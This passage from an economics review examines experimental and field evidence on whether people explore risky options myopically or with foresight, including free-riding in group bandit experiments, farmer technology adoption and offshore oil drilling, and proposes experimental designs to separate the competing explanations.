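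The independent groups therefore show whether people look ahead when they have nobody to learn from. With these payoffs, a myopic agent stops exploring when the belief falls to 0.4, after 41 seconds without a success. A forward-looking agent stops at 0.233, after 119 seconds. At beliefs from 0.233 to about 0.35, where a myopic agent would not explore, players in the independent groups explored about 78 percent of the time. They first switched to the safe action after 76 seconds on average, by which point exploring continuously without a success would have lowered the belief to 0.32. Some games ended before players had given up, so this average probably understates how long they were willing to continue.

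However, part of this persistence may have been habit. In the two games that lasted long enough for beliefs to fall below 0.233, where even a patient agent would stop exploring, players in the independent groups still explored 66 to 76 percent of the time. So the experiment rules out strict myopia, but it doesn't show that people stopped where a planner would.

The common groups behaved very differently:

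| | Pairs, common | Pairs, independent | Threes, common | Threes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where exploring is best whatever partners do | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| The same, at lower beliefs where free-riding can pay | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Players who followed a single cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
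| Switches per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Partners who share a risky action learn from each other's failures, so their beliefs fall faster and they should stop sooner even without free-riding. The first row alone is therefore not evidence of free-riding. In the third row, which compares players at similar beliefs, the common groups explored about 27 percentage points less. Hoelzemann and Klein interpret this as free-riding.

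The second row complicates that reading. At the more optimistic beliefs, a player gains by exploring even if all their partners explore too, yet the common groups explored less than the independent groups, by 22 points in pairs and 30 points in threes. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to free-ride at lower beliefs but misjudged when to start. If so, the gap between common and independent groups should be wider at the beliefs where free-riding is worthwhile. It was significantly wider in pairs but not in threes, so the case for deliberate free-riding is stronger for pairs.

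Players understood that their partners' results mattered. Eye tracking showed that players in pairs directed 61 percent of their looks at their own payoffs in the common groups, compared with 87 percent in the independent groups. Players also earned more in the common groups, by about 20 percent in pairs and 45 percent in threes, although the difference for pairs was only marginally significant.

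However, the participants did not settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, in which everyone explores until the threshold where a lone agent would stop. They switched often and had long spells with a single explorer, which looks more like the turn-taking equilibria of Keller, Rady and Cripps. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling, because turn-taking takes more coordination. They suspect that taking turns appeals to people.

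### Exploring alone

Experiments with one player test foresight more directly because free-riding is impossible. A simple test is to change only how much the future counts, since a myopic agent would not react.

Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested this with the single-player version of the same model. They varied the discount factor, the starting belief and the safe payoff, and subjects responded to all three in the direction theory predicts. This is good evidence that people give the future some weight. But subjects reacted too weakly to the starting belief and the safe payoff, and typically explored less than a forward-looking agent would. Hudja and Woods found no sign that risk aversion or the random ending caused this. Their results are consistent with subjects having mistaken beliefs about exploration.

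The evidence from an older experiment is less clear. Banks, Porter and Olson (1997), in *An experimental analysis of the bandit problem*, compared a setting in which the best strategy is always myopic with one in which it never is. Subjects' behaviour differed between the two settings in the predicted direction. The working-paper version, *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program*, also reports that many individuals' cutoffs drifted over time when they should have stayed constant. Even so, the decision rules that best explained overall behaviour were the ones theory predicts.

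Yet Banks and colleagues found no effect of the discount rate on how long subjects were willing to explore, according to Hudja and Woods (2024) in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*. The two findings are compatible, because people can tell a problem that calls for exploration from one that doesn't and still respond little to a change in the discount rate. Hudja and Woods also warn that the 1997 design made willingness to explore hard to measure, which may have hidden a response.

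Myopia does not seem to explain every error people make when they explore. Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two imaginary airlines. Subjects knew one airline's chance of departing on time but could learn about the other's only by flying with it. They explored too little when the unknown airline looked promising and too much when it looked unpromising. A myopic passenger would make only the first error, because they would never choose the airline that looked worse. A passenger who reacted too weakly to the evidence would make both errors.

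Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, looked for the cause of under-exploration by ruling out candidates one at a time. In the first of three experiments, exploring carried no extra cost, and options with the same average payoff were equally risky. Subjects still explored too little, so search costs and risk aversion could not be the main reason.

The second experiment tested present bias, a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. Anderson asked subjects to state each option's Gittins index, which is the certain payoff that would make a person indifferent between taking it and continuing to explore that option. Present bias should distort these answers by a constant amount, but the distortion changed over time, so present bias did not appear to be the main cause either.

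In the third, subjects again gave indexes that were too low, but they were willing to pay more than the optimal amount to learn an option's true value. Someone who gave the future too little weight would have paid less than the optimal amount. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose odds are unknown, could explain both results, since an ambiguity-averse person avoids the unknown option but will pay to find out about it. It didn't explain everything, though. Subjects' errors changed with the length of the problem but not with small changes in the average and spread of possible payoffs, although the theory requires that they do. Anderson concludes that people also take mental shortcuts.

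### Trying things by accident

When several options are unknown, Hudja and Woods report in their survey, people instead tend to explore too much, choosing options that look worse today more often than an optimal agent would. This could mean that people value information more in this setting, or that some of these choices have nothing to do with information.

Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, found support for the second possibility. Their subjects drew tickets from two or three boxes, each with an unknown chance of paying out. One of two rules best described most subjects' choices. Under both, people tend to choose the box that has paid best, but they also favour the one they chose last and choose partly at random, which matters most when the boxes look similar. Neither rule places any value on information, so a subject following one will sometimes draw from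 a box that looks worse and learn from it without having planned to.

Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) earlier compared a forward-looking rule and a myopic one with several simpler rules of thumb. The rule that best fitted subjects' choices was to stay with an option until it had failed a set number of times in a row. When Hudja and Woods allowed for randomness, rules of this kind no longer fitted best. They also point out that Gans and colleagues gave subjects inaccurate information about the options' past successes.

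Zhang and Yu's conclusion falls between foresight and myopia. Of the models they tried on choices among several options, the best was a learner who gradually forgets old evidence and follows a "partially myopic" policy, which values information but treats the next choice as the last one that can provide any. This policy would be the same as full foresight in the two-period game, but would undervalue exploring in a longer problem.

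Many rules can produce the same choices, so a rule that fits a person's choices well is weak evidence of what they were thinking. Someone following a rule with no foresight can explore a lot, and someone who plans ahead may look myopic if the researcher is wrong about what they believe.

### Farmers, neighbours and oil wells

In field studies, researchers have to infer from people's behaviour both what odds they believe they face and how much weight they give to the future.

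In the American soybean data, Ilin and Shi's forward-looking model fitted better than the myopic one only in the early years, as expected if early adopters were partly exploring. But researchers don't observe farmers' beliefs, and a myopic but optimistic farmer can plant in the same season as a patient but doubtful one. In the two-period model with α = β = 0.5, a myopic farmer plants only if their belief is above 0.667, while a farmer with δ = 0.8 plants only if it is above 0.4.

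In Besley and Case's model of Indian cotton growers, coordination makes no difference to myopic growers, so evidence that a village coordinates its trials would also be evidence that its farmers look ahead. A lack of coordination would not show that farmers are myopic, because they could instead be patient but selfish.

Foster and Rosenzweig's study of high-yielding seed in India has the same limitation. They found that farmers with experienced neighbours earned more from the new seed, and that farmers did not fully take the village's gains from learning into account when deciding how much to plant. Both myopic farmers and patient farmers who care only about their own harvest would behave this way.

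Signs of waiting are more useful, because only a forward-looking agent has a reason to hold off until somebody else has tried. Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, studied farmers deciding whether to grow sunflowers. Farmers who knew a few adopters among their family and friends were more likely to adopt than those who knew none, but those who knew many were less likely to adopt than those who knew a few. The rise fits learning from others, which myopic farmers would also do, but the fall fits free-riding, since a farmer who will soon see many harvests has little to gain from an early trial. Farmers who already knew more about the crop responded less to other people's choices, which also fits learning. But people with many adopters around them may differ in other ways, such as how easily they can sell the crop, so the pattern is suggestive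 but not conclusive.

Oil drilling provides a similar test with more money at stake. When one company drills, its neighbours learn something about their own tracts. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies leases in the Gulf of Mexico that lapsed after a few years if the holder hadn't drilled. Companies drilled more often near the start and end of a lease than in between, which is consistent with their waiting to see what their neighbours would find until the deadline forced a decision.

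A myopic company would drill immediately or not at all, unless its current payoff changed. Oil prices and drilling costs do change that payoff, and a company may delay in the hope of better prices even if it has no neighbours. To attribute the delay to free-riding, a researcher needs to compare tracts whose neighbours are informative with tracts whose neighbours are not. Hoelzemann and Klein created this comparison in the laboratory by making the players' risky actions either common or independent.

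### One refusal, four explanations

Researchers have explained the same behaviour in different ways, sometimes within a single project. Boyce and colleagues attributed it to myopia in their working paper, but to pessimism and error in the published article. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, which contains an earlier version of the single-player experiment, Hudja found support for risk aversion as one reason subjects gave up early. Hudja and Woods reject that explanation in the published article.

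An example shows how little it takes to produce this ambiguity. Suppose a researcher watches a farmer decline to try the new seed in the two-period model, again with α = β = 0.5. The researcher believes that the farmer's δ is 0.9 and that the farmer thinks the seed is good with probability 0.35. A lone farmer like this should plant at any belief above 0.267. Any one of the following small corrections, calculated from the model's formulas, would account for the refusal:

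| Explanation | What would make the farmer refuse | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | δ is below 0.84 | The farmer still refuses after the checks in the next three rows |
| Pessimism | The farmer's belief is below 0.267 | The farmer plants after hearing credible evidence that the odds are 0.35 |
| Dislike of losses | A loss feels at least 1.2 times as bad as its size | The farmer refuses a single planting at a belief of 0.7, with no later season |
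| Free-riding | The farmer is sure to see the result of a neighbour who is planting | The farmer plants if the neighbour's result stays hidden |

The check for a dislike of losses works because, at a belief of 0.7, planting is profitable on average even without later seasons, so neither patience nor information affects the choice. A farmer who feels losses as 1.2 times their size would need a belief of 0.75 to plant for a single season, so they would refuse at 0.7.

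Observing a thousand such farmers refuse wouldn't settle the matter, because each explanation would still fit all of them. If the researcher assumes a value for either the discount factor or the beliefs, any error in it distorts the estimate of the other. Houser and Winter (2001) designed an experiment to address this problem. Their payments fixed everything about subjects' preferences except their discount rate, so the researchers could see how conclusions about the remaining unknowns depended on the decision rule they assumed.

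### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one motive and hold the others fixed, and several of the experiments above do this for one or two motives. Boyce and colleagues changed the partner while keeping the $8 player's own payoffs fixed, which separates free-riding from myopia, but they did not fix starting beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein fixed the starting belief and changed whether a partner's results were informative, but used a single discount rate. Hudja and Woods changed the discount factor, but their subjects had no partners.

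A better design would state the odds at the start, put each person in both a common and an independent group, vary the chance that the game continues, and measure each person's attitude to losses with a bet that gives no information. A person who doesn't respond to changes in the chance of continuing is myopic, and one who explores less in the common group than in the independent group is free-riding.

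Such a design still relies on players updating their beliefs correctly. Hoelzemann and Klein considered showing the current belief on the screen but feared it would nudge players towards certain choices. Kwon's *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit* instead uses an information structure that makes belief updating trivial whatever sequence of results a player sees.

Selling information separately from the risky action, as in Anderson's third experiment, would also help distinguish myopia from dislike of the gamble. In the farmer example, the expected first-season loss from planting is 0.24, while the result of one trial is worth 0.39 to a farmer with a belief of 0.35 and a δ of 0.9. A myopic farmer would pay nothing for a report of the same trial on identical soil, so a farmer who refuses to plant but would pay 0.30 for the report understands the value of information and dislikes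 the gamble.

Boyce and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraemer, Nöth and Weber (2006) in which subjects bought too much information, and several others in which people seemed to value it too little. So paying a high price for a report shows that a person cares about later choices, but the price doesn't measure their patience precisely.

Laboratory experiments also can't show how much weight people give to distant rewards, such as a farmer's harvest five years away. Experimenters set the weight of the future through the number of rounds or the chance that the game will end, and subjects collect their money the same day. The experiments can still show whether people plan ahead when the future counts for a given amount.

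A field experiment could get closer by changing the length of farmers' leases. Suppose a landowner randomly offers some tenants a two-season lease and others a long lease on similar land, and everyone starts with a belief of 0.4 in the new seed. If the two seasons count equally, the short lease gives a δ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.571, so a forward-looking tenant would not plant the seed. A long lease with a δ of 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.267, so a forward-looking tenant would plant it. Myopic tenants would not plant it under either lease. The landowner could also vary whether tenants see each other's harvests, which would show how much of any remaining reluctance comes from waiting for a neighbour to try the seed.
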